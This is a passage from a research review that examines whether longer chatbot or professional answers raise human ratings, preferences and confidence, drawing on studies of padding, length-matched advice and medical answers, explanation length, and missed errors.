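Another evaluation raises the same concern. Three graduate students rated answers to which Xu and colleagues had added notes or citation markers, including a note that a known extremist had provided the answer. Every average fell between 2.96 and 3.04. The students may have been impartial, or they may have seen that the substance was the same and given a 3 each time. Xu and colleagues do not describe any pairs with a known difference in quality, which would have shown whether the students used the rest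 of the scale when they should.

### Crowdworkers who preferred the shorter answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied their rewriting method, described earlier, to answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. They showed the longer and shorter versions side by side to crowdworkers from the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, and asked which they preferred. Three people judged each pair. They could declare a tie and had to explain their choice in writing.

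The majority of raters favoured the longer answer in only 33.7% of cases, which appears to be 30 of the 89 pairs that remained after Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and three-way splits. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 24% to 44%, so the preference for shorter answers is unlikely to be due to chance. Reward models favoured the longer answer 60.1% of the time.

Individual preferences were weaker than the majority figure suggests, because majority voting exaggerates any preference the raters share. If each rater had a 39% chance of choosing the longer answer, it would win the majority about 34% of the time. The raters also disagreed often. The reported agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three chose the same answer in only about 14 of the 89 pairs. If they had picked one of the two answers at random, all three would have agreed in about 22 pairs, although this comparison ignores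 the raters' option to declare a tie.

As the exercise example showed, the longer answers added some facts, which should have helped them if raters valued the information. But the rewrite also replaced plain English with phrases such as "cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification". Raters who chose the shorter version may have been rejecting this style rather than the length. The result is good evidence that lengthening an answer doesn't reliably make people prefer it, but weaker evidence that they dislike length itself.

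### Why the results conflict

The three experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to identify the cause of the disagreement.

| Study | Texts | Growth in length | Raters | Shown to each rater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and colleagues | 10 conference reviews | 268 to 755 words on average | 458 researchers | One version of the review | Padded version scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale |
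| Xu and colleagues | 250 pairs of answers to test questions | 28 to 44 words in the wordier example | 6 graduate students | Both versions | Rewrite averaged 2.94 for overall quality, where 3 means equivalent |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | 100 pairs of answers to Chatbot Arena questions | 10 to 41 words in the example | Up to 300 crowdworkers | Both versions | Longer version won 33.7% of majority verdicts |

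Goldberg and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both collected overall and per-quality ratings, so the type of rating doesn't explain why their results differ. Padding raised all the scores in the peer-review trial by Goldberg and colleagues, while all the averages for the reworded answers in the other study stayed near 3. The results differ most on two similar qualities. Coverage rose by 0.83 points in the peer-review trial, while completeness averaged 0.04 points below neutral for the reworded answers. The wording of the questions could still explain some of this difference, because evaluators of a review judged whether it covered what it should, while the graduate students judged whether the rewrite had lost anything.

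The amount of padding could explain why the graduate students showed no effect, depending on how people respond to extra words. Suppose ratings rise by a fixed amount each time a text doubles in length. The peer reviews went through about 1.5 doublings and gained 0.56 points. An answer that grows from 28 to 44 words goes through about 0.65 of a doubling, so it should gain about 0.24 points on a 7-point scale, or 0.16 on a 5-point scale. That would put the average for overall quality near 3.16, which the confidence interval excludes. But if each extra word adds the same amount, 16 words would raise the rating by only about 0.01, far too little to detect. (Both calculations assume that the example is typical and that all the rewrites were wordier.)

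The amount of padding is a weaker explanation for the crowdworkers' preference for shorter answers. The longer version in the example had four times as many words as the shorter one, a bigger proportional increase than in the peer reviews, so it should have benefited at least as much if proportional growth mattered most. If the number of added words mattered most, the benefit should have been small, since the example added 31 words and the average peer review gained 487, but the added words still shouldn't have hurt the answer.

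*PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and AI judgments on multilingual data, found that people chose the longer answer more often as the difference in length grew, but that the preference weakened once the difference passed 100 words. This hints that people may like some extra length but tire of too much. However, the answers also varied in content, and the researchers suspect that some of the longest contained gibberish. A simple limit on how much extra length people like also fits poorly with the peer-review trial, where nearly 500 extra words still raised the scores.

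Whether people saw one version or both seems to explain the three results better. An evaluator who sees only a 755-word review can't tell that 268 words would have covered the same points, and may mistake length for thoroughness, especially when skimming. A reader who sees both versions can tell that the longer one says little more, and may ignore the extra words or hold them against it. This would explain the higher scores for padded peer reviews, the neutral ratings from the graduate students and the crowdworkers' preference for brevity.

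Evaluators in the wider conference study rated all the reviews of their assigned paper, so those in the trial may have compared a padded review with others of normal length. The padded review would then have looked unusually long, but the comparison would not have revealed the padding, because the other reviews made different points.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) provides some evidence against this explanation. Length should have been more persuasive when people rated responses separately, but their ratings did not increase with length. The responses weren't padded copies of one another, however, so the longer ones may have been worse in other respects. The explanation remains plausible but untested, since no experiment has shown people the same padded texts both alone and beside their originals.

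If this is right, raters comparing two answers should rarely choose one because it is padded. Those who choose the longer answer would mostly be responding to detail, or to apparent detail when the two answers make different points and padding is harder to recognise. Padding would be more of a problem when people score answers one at a time.

The reader's situation may also matter, because raters judge answers they don't need to use. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a scenario study by Yu and colleagues in which a verbose restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision when they were dining with friends, but not when dining alone. In a second study, the benefit appeared only when people knew little about their companion. The extra words may have given useful reasons rather than padding, and comfort with a decision is closer to confidence (covered in a later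 section) than to preference.

Researchers could run a better test with answers that already exist. In *ConCISE*, Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to lengthen answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages by adding filler and restating points, without adding new facts. Three people rated how concise the answers were and picked the more concise of two, but weren't asked which they preferred. An automatic measure of how far each answer could be compressed matched the human choices in up to 94% of comparisons, so the raters could probably recognise padding when they were looking for it.

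A study could test whether the side-by-side view makes the difference by showing some people both versions of these answers and others only one. It could also use the expansion pairs that Soumik gave to AI judges. Someone would first have to check GPT-4o's texts by hand, because the instructions from Ghafari and colleagues also asked for "extra explanations", which can easily introduce new information despite the ban on it.

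## Comparisons that match or adjust for length

Other researchers ask whether people prefer answers from a chatbot or a human professional, instead of padding an answer. Chatbots usually write much more than professionals, so a preference for the chatbot could be a preference for longer text. One study tested this by making the lengths about equal. The others measured length or related it to ratings, which can't separate the effect of length from the effect of detail.

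### Advice columns at natural and matched length

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, ran two surveys that differed mainly in the length of the chatbot's answers. They had GPT-4 answer 50 dilemmas, five from each of ten well-known advice columns, such as Dear Abby and The Ethicist. In the first survey they set no word limit, and GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words, compared with 142 for the columnists'. In the second they told GPT-4 to use fewer words than the columnist had, and its average fell to 143.

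The first survey had 404 crowdworkers and the second had 401. Each worker read one dilemma with both answers, unlabelled, and chose which was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better overall. When asked afterwards which answer came from a computer, 54% guessed correctly in the first survey and 49% in the second, no better than chance, so feelings about AI can't explain much of the result.

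ChatGPT won clearly on every question in both surveys. Howe and colleagues give the percentages only in a chart. The technology news site The Decoder puts them at about 70% to 85% in the first survey and slightly lower in the second. The reported test statistics allow a closer estimate. If a share p of n people choose ChatGPT, then

t = (p − 0.5)/√(p(1 − p)/(n − 1)).

In the matched survey, t for "better overall" was 10.2 with 400 usable responses, so p was about 73%. For the first survey, the formula gives only a minimum for p, because that survey's analysis also allowed for differences between dilemmas, which lowers t for the same share of votes.

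| Which answer was more... | ChatGPT's share, natural length | ChatGPT's share, matched length |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | at least 79% | 75% |
| Complete | at least 81% | 77% |
| Empathetic | at least 76% | 69% |
| Helpful | at least 78% | 74% |
| Better overall | at least 77% | 73% |

(One further question provides a check. Asked who should answer their own dilemma, 77% and 85% of workers preferred a human. The formula gives 75% and 84%.)

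Nearly three-quarters of the workers still preferred ChatGPT once the lengths matched, so something other than length must have mattered. If length were the only reason for their preference, they should have split about evenly.

Length may still have had an effect. The overall preference for ChatGPT fell by at least four percentage points, or about a sixth of its original advantage in log-odds. The standard error of that drop is around three points, so the true drop could be zero or twice as large. Empathy fell furthest, by at least seven points, perhaps because expressions of sympathy are easy to cut when space is short. But halving an answer removes detail as well as length, so even a precisely measured drop would reflect the effects of both.

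The match also holds only on average. Howe and colleagues say that GPT-4 rarely hit the columnist's exact word count, and they don't report how far apart the individual pairs were. Columnists write partly to entertain other readers. For example, an article about the surveys in The Conversation quotes a columnist's advice to try a long-distance relationship, which ends by claiming the support of dolphins. If columnists used some of their 142 words for jokes, ChatGPT could have fitted in more advice at the same length, which would help explain why 77% of workers still found its answers more complete.

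### Physicians who write 50 words

In studies of health answers, the difference in length is often larger. The best-known comparison, by Ayers and colleagues (2023), used physicians' replies to questions on a Reddit forum. Howe and colleagues point out that these replies averaged 52 words and that some were as short as 17. They argue that such brief replies are a poor test of empathy because the physicians often weren't trying to show any.

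Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, repeated the comparison with 65 of the same questions and 1,454 online participants, who each read one answer. The chatbot's answers averaged 3.25 out of 5 for empathy, while the physicians' averaged 2.60. The researchers report no adjustment for length, so their replication doesn't show how much of the difference is due to length.

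Ruben and colleagues had trained assistants code 13 features of the answers on a three-point scale. The largest difference was in how hurried the writer seemed, with physicians averaging 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. A short reply can easily seem hurried, but so can a curt one of any length. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, and the researchers warn that these physicians may write differently to their own patients.

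Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, compared AI replies to 59 patient messages with the replies clinicians had written in patients' electronic health records. Thirty members of the public rated their satisfaction with the replies, giving the AI replies an average of 3.96 out of 5 and the clinicians' replies 3.05. The AI replies were nearly six times as long, averaging 1,471 characters against 254 (roughly 240 words against 40).

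Kim and colleagues then related length to satisfaction separately for each source, adjusting for the raters' age, sex, race and ethnicity. Among clinicians' replies the standardised coefficient was 0.23 (P = .002), so a reply one standard deviation longer scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on satisfaction. Among AI replies it was 0.10 (P = .16), too small to distinguish from zero. Kim and colleagues suggest that the "extreme brevity" of some replies may lower satisfaction.

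These regressions can't show what would happen if clinicians and AI wrote equally long replies, because their replies hardly overlap in length. Two standard deviations above the clinicians' average is about 650 characters, and two below the AI's average is about 690. Any estimate of the AI's advantage at equal length would depend on extending one group's trend to lengths at which that group wrote almost no replies.

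### Do extra words stop helping?

Kim and colleagues' two coefficients are only weak evidence that very short answers lower satisfaction much more than further length raises it. One coefficient is statistically significant and the other isn't, but the difference between them, 0.13, has a standard error of about 0.10 and could easily be due to chance.

The comparison is more informative per character, because the AI replies varied about twice as much in length. An extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.12 standard deviations more satisfaction among clinicians' replies and 0.03 among AI replies. By a rough calculation, that difference is a little over twice its standard error. It supports diminishing returns, but not necessarily a length beyond which satisfaction stops rising. If satisfaction rose by the same amount with every doubling of length, 100 extra characters should matter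 almost six times as much at 254 characters as at 1,471. The observed ratio is between four and five, so a constant gain per doubling fits the data about as well as a penalty for short replies followed by a plateau.

The results by specialty are less consistent with a penalty for brevity. The coefficient was 0.01 for internal medicine, where the penalty should have been easiest to see because clinicians wrote the shortest replies, averaging 146 characters. Endocrinology clinicians wrote more than twice as much, at 362 characters, but satisfaction was nearly the same (2.90 against 2.94). With 42 to 78 ratings per specialty, chance could explain much of this, but brevity clearly wasn't the only thing that displeased people.

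In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) asked people directly whether answers were too long or too short. They collected 200 real questions about weight-loss surgery in Germany and had GPT-4o and two human specialists answer them. Another specialist corrected the answers where necessary. Then 189 patients compared the answers without knowing who wrote them.

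Patients found the physicians' answers somewhat too short and the AI's slightly too long, with average ratings of 2.4 and 3.4 on a scale where 1 meant far too short, 3 ideal and 5 far too long. The physicians' answers averaged 262 characters and the AI's 607. This pattern held in every education group except the three people with no formal qualification, who gave both sources 3.8.

The AI's average was only a little closer to the ideal, but 64.9% of patients preferred its answers and 18.5% preferred the physicians'. Patients may mind a missing explanation more than a few extra sentences, or they may have preferred the AI's answers for reasons unrelated to length. The AI scored 4.1 for empathy against the physicians' 3.2, and 4.5 against 3.4 on an item that combined completeness with satisfaction. The study can't separate these two possibilities because Vedder and colleagues didn't compare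 answers of equal length.

Opinion was even more one-sided when the replies differed more in length. Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026), in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, showed 224 people in Germany one question from a health forum, with a 55-word reply from a physiotherapist and a 290-word reply from ChatGPT. Of the participants, 86.6% found the AI reply's length more appropriate, and 1.8% found the physiotherapist's more appropriate.

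The physiotherapist recommended a back-care programme in general terms, while the AI described specific exercises under numbered headings. People who wanted to know which exercises to do could reasonably find 55 words too few. Everyone read the human reply first, and the study used only one pair of replies. Schulz and colleagues advise caution because the replies differed so much in length and structure.

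In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT at answering questions about medicines, although their median answer had 77 words and the chatbot's had 186. This fits the idea that a professional who writes enough loses little by writing less than a chatbot. But each of the three evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers in at least 69 of 70 cases, so they may have marked those answers down because a chatbot wrote them.

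Together, these studies make it plausible that raters penalize very short answers, particularly those of around 50 words or fewer. They don't establish the length beyond which more words stop helping. The advice surveys suggest that 140 extra words add fairly little to an answer that already has 140, but that estimate includes the effect of the detail lost in the shorter answers.

### Accuracy ratings that rise with length

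Human and AI writers differ in many ways besides length, so it helps to compare answers that all come from AI. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026) put 26 questions about hip-replacement surgery to five AI systems. Three orthopaedic surgeons judged the 130 answers against a German clinical guideline and agreed on an accuracy score from 1 to 4 for each.

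Among answers to the same question, each doubling of the word count multiplied the odds of a higher accuracy rating by 16.2 (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 38.7). If one answer had an even chance of reaching a given rating, one with twice as many words would have a 94% chance. The multiplier fell to 10.3 after adjusting for which system wrote the answer, so better systems writing more doesn't fully explain the pattern.

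Alalman and colleagues warn that this exploratory analysis can't show that longer answers cause higher ratings. The five systems' answers averaged only 32 to 78 words, and the two systems with the shortest answers more often omitted or simplified core recommendations. An answer could get the top accuracy score only if it needed no clarification, so a correct but incomplete answer could lose points for accuracy, and extra words that completed it would justifiably raise its score.

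They also argue that length alone doesn't determine the ratings, because GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4o with 20% fewer words. This is weak evidence. If the overall pattern holds, GPT-4o's extra words, only a third of a doubling, should multiply the odds by about 2.1 to 2.5. The estimated odds ratio between the two systems was 1.47, with a confidence interval of 0.23 to 9.21, so the data are compatible with either the full length pattern or no length pattern.

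The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study tended to choose the longer of two answers, but they rated long answers much worse than short ones. When the researchers divided answers into short and long, about half of the accuracy ratings for long answers were negative, meaning misleading or unsafe, compared with about a quarter for short answers. The figures for harmlessness were almost the same.

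Difficult cases may explain much of this. Accuracy failures were also more common with longer case descriptions than with shorter ones (38.7% against 23.7%), and a complicated case could lead a chatbot to write more and make more mistakes. The models also didn't all answer the same cases. The result is good evidence that long answers can be unsafe, but not that adding words to an answer makes it dangerous.

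The winning answers were also usually rated at least as safe as the ones they beat. The clinicians gave the winner a higher harmlessness score in 54% of comparisons, an equal score in 42%, and a lower score in only 4%. For short answers, the models that clinicians preferred tended to score higher on accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.62), but for long answers there was no relation (0.01). Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on about a dozen models.

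### Short answers to simple questions

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* states that users often prefer short answers for simple tasks, citing *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (2024). For that study, Juneja, Lamba and colleagues interviewed non-technical people about the explanations Google and Bing give for why a search result appears. The interviewees mostly wanted such explanations for complex and critical tasks.

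This supports the claim only by analogy, because not wanting to know why a search engine chose a page is different from wanting a shorter answer from a chatbot. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* doesn't support the claim directly either, because it measures how much longer chatbots' answers are than a minimal answer its researchers wrote, rather than which answer users prefer.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, had 24 people put questions to two chatbots, one that answered immediately and one that first asked three, five or seven clarifying questions. For questions that an earlier study had rated as poorly suited to conversation, such as where to watch a particular series, satisfaction was 4.36 out of 5 with immediate answers and between 4.13 and 4.20 with clarifying questions. For questions that suited conversation, satisfaction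 was 3.64 with immediate answers and 4.33 after seven clarifying questions.

Several participants said that they preferred direct answers when a question was simple or they were in a hurry. But the differences on the less conversational questions were small, and each average came from only 10 to 28 conversations. Huang and colleagues also varied the number of exchanges rather than the length of the answer, and a person who dislikes seven clarifying questions might still welcome a long reply.

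Vedder and colleagues' length ratings are more direct evidence, because the specialists had graded each question's difficulty. A straight line between the physicians' and the AI's average ratings gives a rough estimate of the length patients would have called ideal.

| Difficulty | Physicians' length and rating | AI's length and rating | Estimated ideal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (97 questions) | 162 characters, 2.3 | 489 characters, 3.3 | 390 characters |
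| Medium (90 questions) | 282 characters, 2.5 | 674 characters, 3.4 | 500 characters |
| Hard (13 questions) | 345 characters, 2.6 | 659 characters, 3.5 | 480 characters |

The estimates suggest that patients wanted answers to easy questions to be about a fifth shorter, in characters, than answers to medium or hard ones. These estimates are approximate because the two sources differed in content as well as length, and a patient may call an answer too short because it left something out. Even for an easy question, such as how long to watch their protein intake after surgery, patients didn't want the shortest possible answer. The physicians' typical reply of 162 characters, a sentence or two, seemed too short to them, and the estimated ideal was more than twice as long.

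## Longer explanations and belief that an answer is correct

Whether patients find an answer too short is partly a matter of taste, but researchers can check patients' confidence that an answer is correct against an answer key. If a longer explanation raises confidence in wrong answers as much as in right ones, the extra words mislead people, whether or not they enjoy reading them.

### Nine explanations for one answer

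Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether longer explanations make people more likely to believe an answer is correct. They reported it in *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (2024) and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. For their second experiment, they recruited 179 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific. Each person read 40 questions with a chatbot's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

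The researchers first asked the chatbot each question and recorded its answer. In a second prompt, they gave it the question and that answer and asked it to explain why it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of the answer. They set no limit on the long explanations and asked for as few words as possible in the short ones. For the third length, they removed the reasons, leaving only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The three levels of certainty and three lengths produced nine versions of each response, all with the same answer.

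| Chatbot and type of question | Participants | Median words, long | Median words, short | Median words, bare statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 60 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 60 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 59 | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Participants saw each question once, in one of the nine versions. Each question appeared about equally often in every version across participants, so an easy question couldn't favour one length over another. The wording about certainty was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

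Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the chatbots found hard, and the chatbots answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Participants mostly couldn't do better, so they had little besides the chatbot's text to help them judge whether its answer was correct. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the chatbot's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the chatbot was right 39% of the time.

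### How much confidence rose

Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF = P(data if there is a difference) / P(data if there is no difference).

A value of 1 favours neither hypothesis. By the convention the researchers use, a value above 10 is strong evidence of a difference, and a value between 1/10 and 1/3 is moderate evidence of no difference.

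Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones (Bayes factor 25). Someone who began with even odds on whether length matters should end up about 96% sure that it does. The evidence that short explanations raised confidence above bare statements was even stronger (Bayes factor above 100), although short explanations added only 15 to 25 words, while long ones added a further 40 to 81. The presence of an explanation may therefore matter more than its length.

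The size of the effect can only be estimated roughly, because Steyvers and colleagues show the average confidence ratings only in a chart and a Bayes factor doesn't measure effect size. If the test compared each person's average ratings for long and short explanations, a Bayes factor of 25 from 179 people implies a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Around six in ten participants would then have given the long explanations a higher average. If individual ratings typically vary by about 25 percentage points, the average rise was only about three points.

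People also paid attention to what the explanations said, and the wording about certainty had a larger effect than length. Changing "not sure" to "somewhat sure", and "somewhat sure" to "sure", gave Bayes factors above 100 in each of the three groups separately, whereas the Bayes factors for length required combining all three groups.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

More confidence would be welcome if it went mainly to correct answers. To check whether it did, Steyvers and colleagues calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

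Suppose someone rates three correct answers at 80%, 60% and 50%, and two wrong answers at 70% and 40%. The correct answer has the higher rating in four of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. If a longer explanation added ten points to all five ratings, the AUC would still be 0.67. The AUC therefore measures how well people separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how confident they are overall.

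The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The Bayes factor for this comparison was 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if length made no difference than if it did. A bare statement contains no reasoning, so the 0.57 presumably reflects what people already knew about the question. People did no better with long explanations, even though these gave them roughly 60 to 115 words in which they might have spotted a flaw.

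UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, summarises this as higher confidence in longer explanations even when the extra length "didn't improve answer accuracy". That wording is slightly off, since the chatbot's answer was the same at every length. The extra length didn't improve people's ability to judge whether that answer was correct.

The chatbots' own probabilities were far more informative. A language model computes these for each possible answer, and users don't normally see them. They gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read ordinary explanations in the first experiment. Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed the second experiment using only the ratings where the stated certainty matched the chatbot's probability, and the AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. They tuned the cut-offs for a match on the same data, which probably inflates the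 result a little, but the increase suggests that people can use a cue when it is informative.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants processed the explanations at a "shallow" level and used length as a cue to accuracy. Participants may instead have read carefully but known too little physics or law to spot a bad argument, and so found a fuller argument more credible. Either would produce higher confidence and a flat AUC. In the first experiment, participants who rated their own expertise above 50% did no better, although self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for testing real experts.

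### Reasons that changed with the length

The chatbot wrote the long and short explanations separately, so they differ in reasoning as well as in length. One published example asks what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The correct answer is velocity. The long "sure" explanation says that joined carts must move at the same velocity and that their different masses rule out equal momentum and kinetic energy. The short one says that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false (momentum is conserved).

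The "not sure" versions differ even more. The long one ends with an argument that A is most likely right, while the short one ends with a statement that the correct answer is D. A participant who read closely would have good reason to trust the long versions more. It's unclear how often this happened, but some of the extra confidence may have come from better arguments rather than more words.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, kept more of the text fixed and found almost no effect of length. Their 752 participants, playing hiring managers, studied ten past hiring decisions, judged 40 candidates, and could revise each judgment after seeing an AI's recommendation. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

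One group saw the recommendation with no reasoning, one saw it with brief reasoning and one saw it with extensive reasoning. The extensive version gave three arguments, and the brief version gave only the first. In the published example, the brief text has about 60 words and the extensive text about 180, and the argument they share is worded identically.

For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same information. Participants' final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time without reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. For the other 20, participants also saw a personality rating that they knew the AI lacked, and agreement was 77.3%, 81.3% and 81.7%. For these 20 candidates, the first argument added four points, and the other two together added less than half a point.

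That is fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that tripling the length of an argument needn't make it more persuasive, even when the extra words contain new reasons. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.7 points on the gap between brief and extensive reasoning for the first 20 candidates, so the true gap could be zero or as much as two points.

The result also doesn't directly contradict the one from Steyvers and colleagues. Hiring is a yes-or-no decision, and a three-point rise in confidence will rarely change it. The hiring managers had also seen the past decisions and formed their own view before the AI's text appeared, whereas most people facing an unfamiliar physics question had no view of their own. Length may influence people more when they have nothing else to judge by.

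### Explaining an answer at all

A larger change is to add an explanation to an answer that had none. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 American adults on Prolific in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied patient messages.) The factual questions each had two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. In a pilot, fewer than half of people had answered any given question correctly.

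Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with three links to sources. The researchers made the version without an explanation by deleting everything after the first statement, which cut the Brazil example from 93 words to 12. The shorter answers therefore also had none of the supporting facts.

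The figures below are for responses without links.

| Measure | Right answer, no explanation | Right answer, explanation | Wrong answer, no explanation | Wrong answer, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant gave Theta's answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
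| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

People relied on wrong answers more than on right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. The relevant comparison is within each pair of columns. Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points.

The second figure alone could be due to chance, since its standard error is about three points. But the increase for wrong answers was larger (8.7 points) when the responses also had links. Averaged over responses with and without links, explanations raised agreement with right answers by about nine points and with wrong answers by about seven. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out, and participants' overall accuracy rose by only about one point.

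When a wrong answer came with an explanation, people were less than half as likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This drop may matter as much as the rise in agreement, because a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

Links worked differently. Without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Yet confidence rose in both cases, even though people clicked on a link in only about 28% of these responses. (Kim and colleagues measured confidence in the participant's own final answer, while Steyvers and colleagues measured it in the chatbot's.)

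There is also some sign that people read the explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

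### Full reasoning traces and shorter summaries

Some chatbots write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. These traces are often very long, and many companies show users only a summary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared traces with summaries in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, so their study is a partial test of length.

The experiment assigned 125 high school graduates to five conditions, with 25 in each. Participants judged whether a chatbot's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Four of the answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw either the full reasoning trace from the model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace in under 250 words,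 an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, or a set of arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct | Said it helped them understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | Not asked |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
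| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

People who read the full trace accepted more correct answers than those who read the summary (75% against 66%) and slightly more wrong ones (54% against 51%). Both differences suggest greater trust in longer text, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments. The standard errors of the two differences are around six and seven points, so either difference could easily be due to chance.

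The summary also loses content. In the published example, the trace for a calculus problem is several hundred words long, shows every step of the integration and includes two checks on whether a shortcut is valid. The summary omits the checks and replaces most of the integration with a remark that the calculations give the result. Someone with enough mathematics could test the trace line by line but would have to take the summary on trust. If traces do lead people to accept more right answers, the reason may be that readers can check the steps, rather than that traces are longer.

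Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness", but their figures don't support this very well. Adding the trace to the answer raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The explanation defending the answer fits their description better, since people who read it accepted more answers of both kinds. But the increase for wrong answers was less than four points and could easily be due to chance.

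The last column of the table gives some support to the earlier suggestion that people can like a text less and still trust it more. Fewer people said the trace helped them understand how the chatbot reached its answer than said so of the summary, yet they accepted 64.5% of the answers that came with the trace and 58.5% of those that came with the summary. However, understanding isn't quite the same as preference, and these differences are small for the sample.

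The arguments for and against could run to 500 words, twice the limit for the one-sided explanation. People who read them accepted fewer answers overall (57.3% compared with 66.0%) and the fewest wrong answers of any group. They seem to have taken some notice of the reasons to doubt an answer as well as the reasons to believe it.

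## Errors that raters miss in long answers

A rater may notice a wrong date and accept the answer anyway because the rest seems right. Researchers who study missed errors therefore have to decide whether accepting a wrong answer counts as missing the error, and their choice can change the apparent effect of answer length.

### What counts as a miss

Studies can measure how often raters miss errors per error or per answer. Suppose an answer about a city gives the wrong population, founding date and river, and a rater spots only the wrong date. The rater has missed two of the three errors. In a per-answer measure, this counts as a miss if the task was to find every error, but not if flagging the answer as wrong was enough. These measures can differ most for long answers, which have room for several errors.

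A miss rate also means little without the false alarm rate, because a rater who rejects every answer never misses an error, but does so without telling right answers from wrong ones.

Raters may also catch more errors if they are warned to expect them. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fakes of Varying Shades* with 419 crowdworkers in the United States. Each person rated the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5, a third true, a third subtly false and a third blatantly false. In one example, the true answer gave a colour as white, the subtly false one as a "pale violet hue" and the blatantly false one as neon green. Half of the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The warning lowered accuracy ratings for both kinds of false answer but did not significantly change ratings for true ones. The effect was small, perhaps because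 having to rate accuracy already gave everyone a reason to look for mistakes.

People who use a chatbot to get something done have less reason than raters to look for errors. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review 18 studies of how people respond to AI output that may be wrong. They note that people rarely judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. Of the remedies they reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. None of the studies in their table set out to vary the length of an answer.

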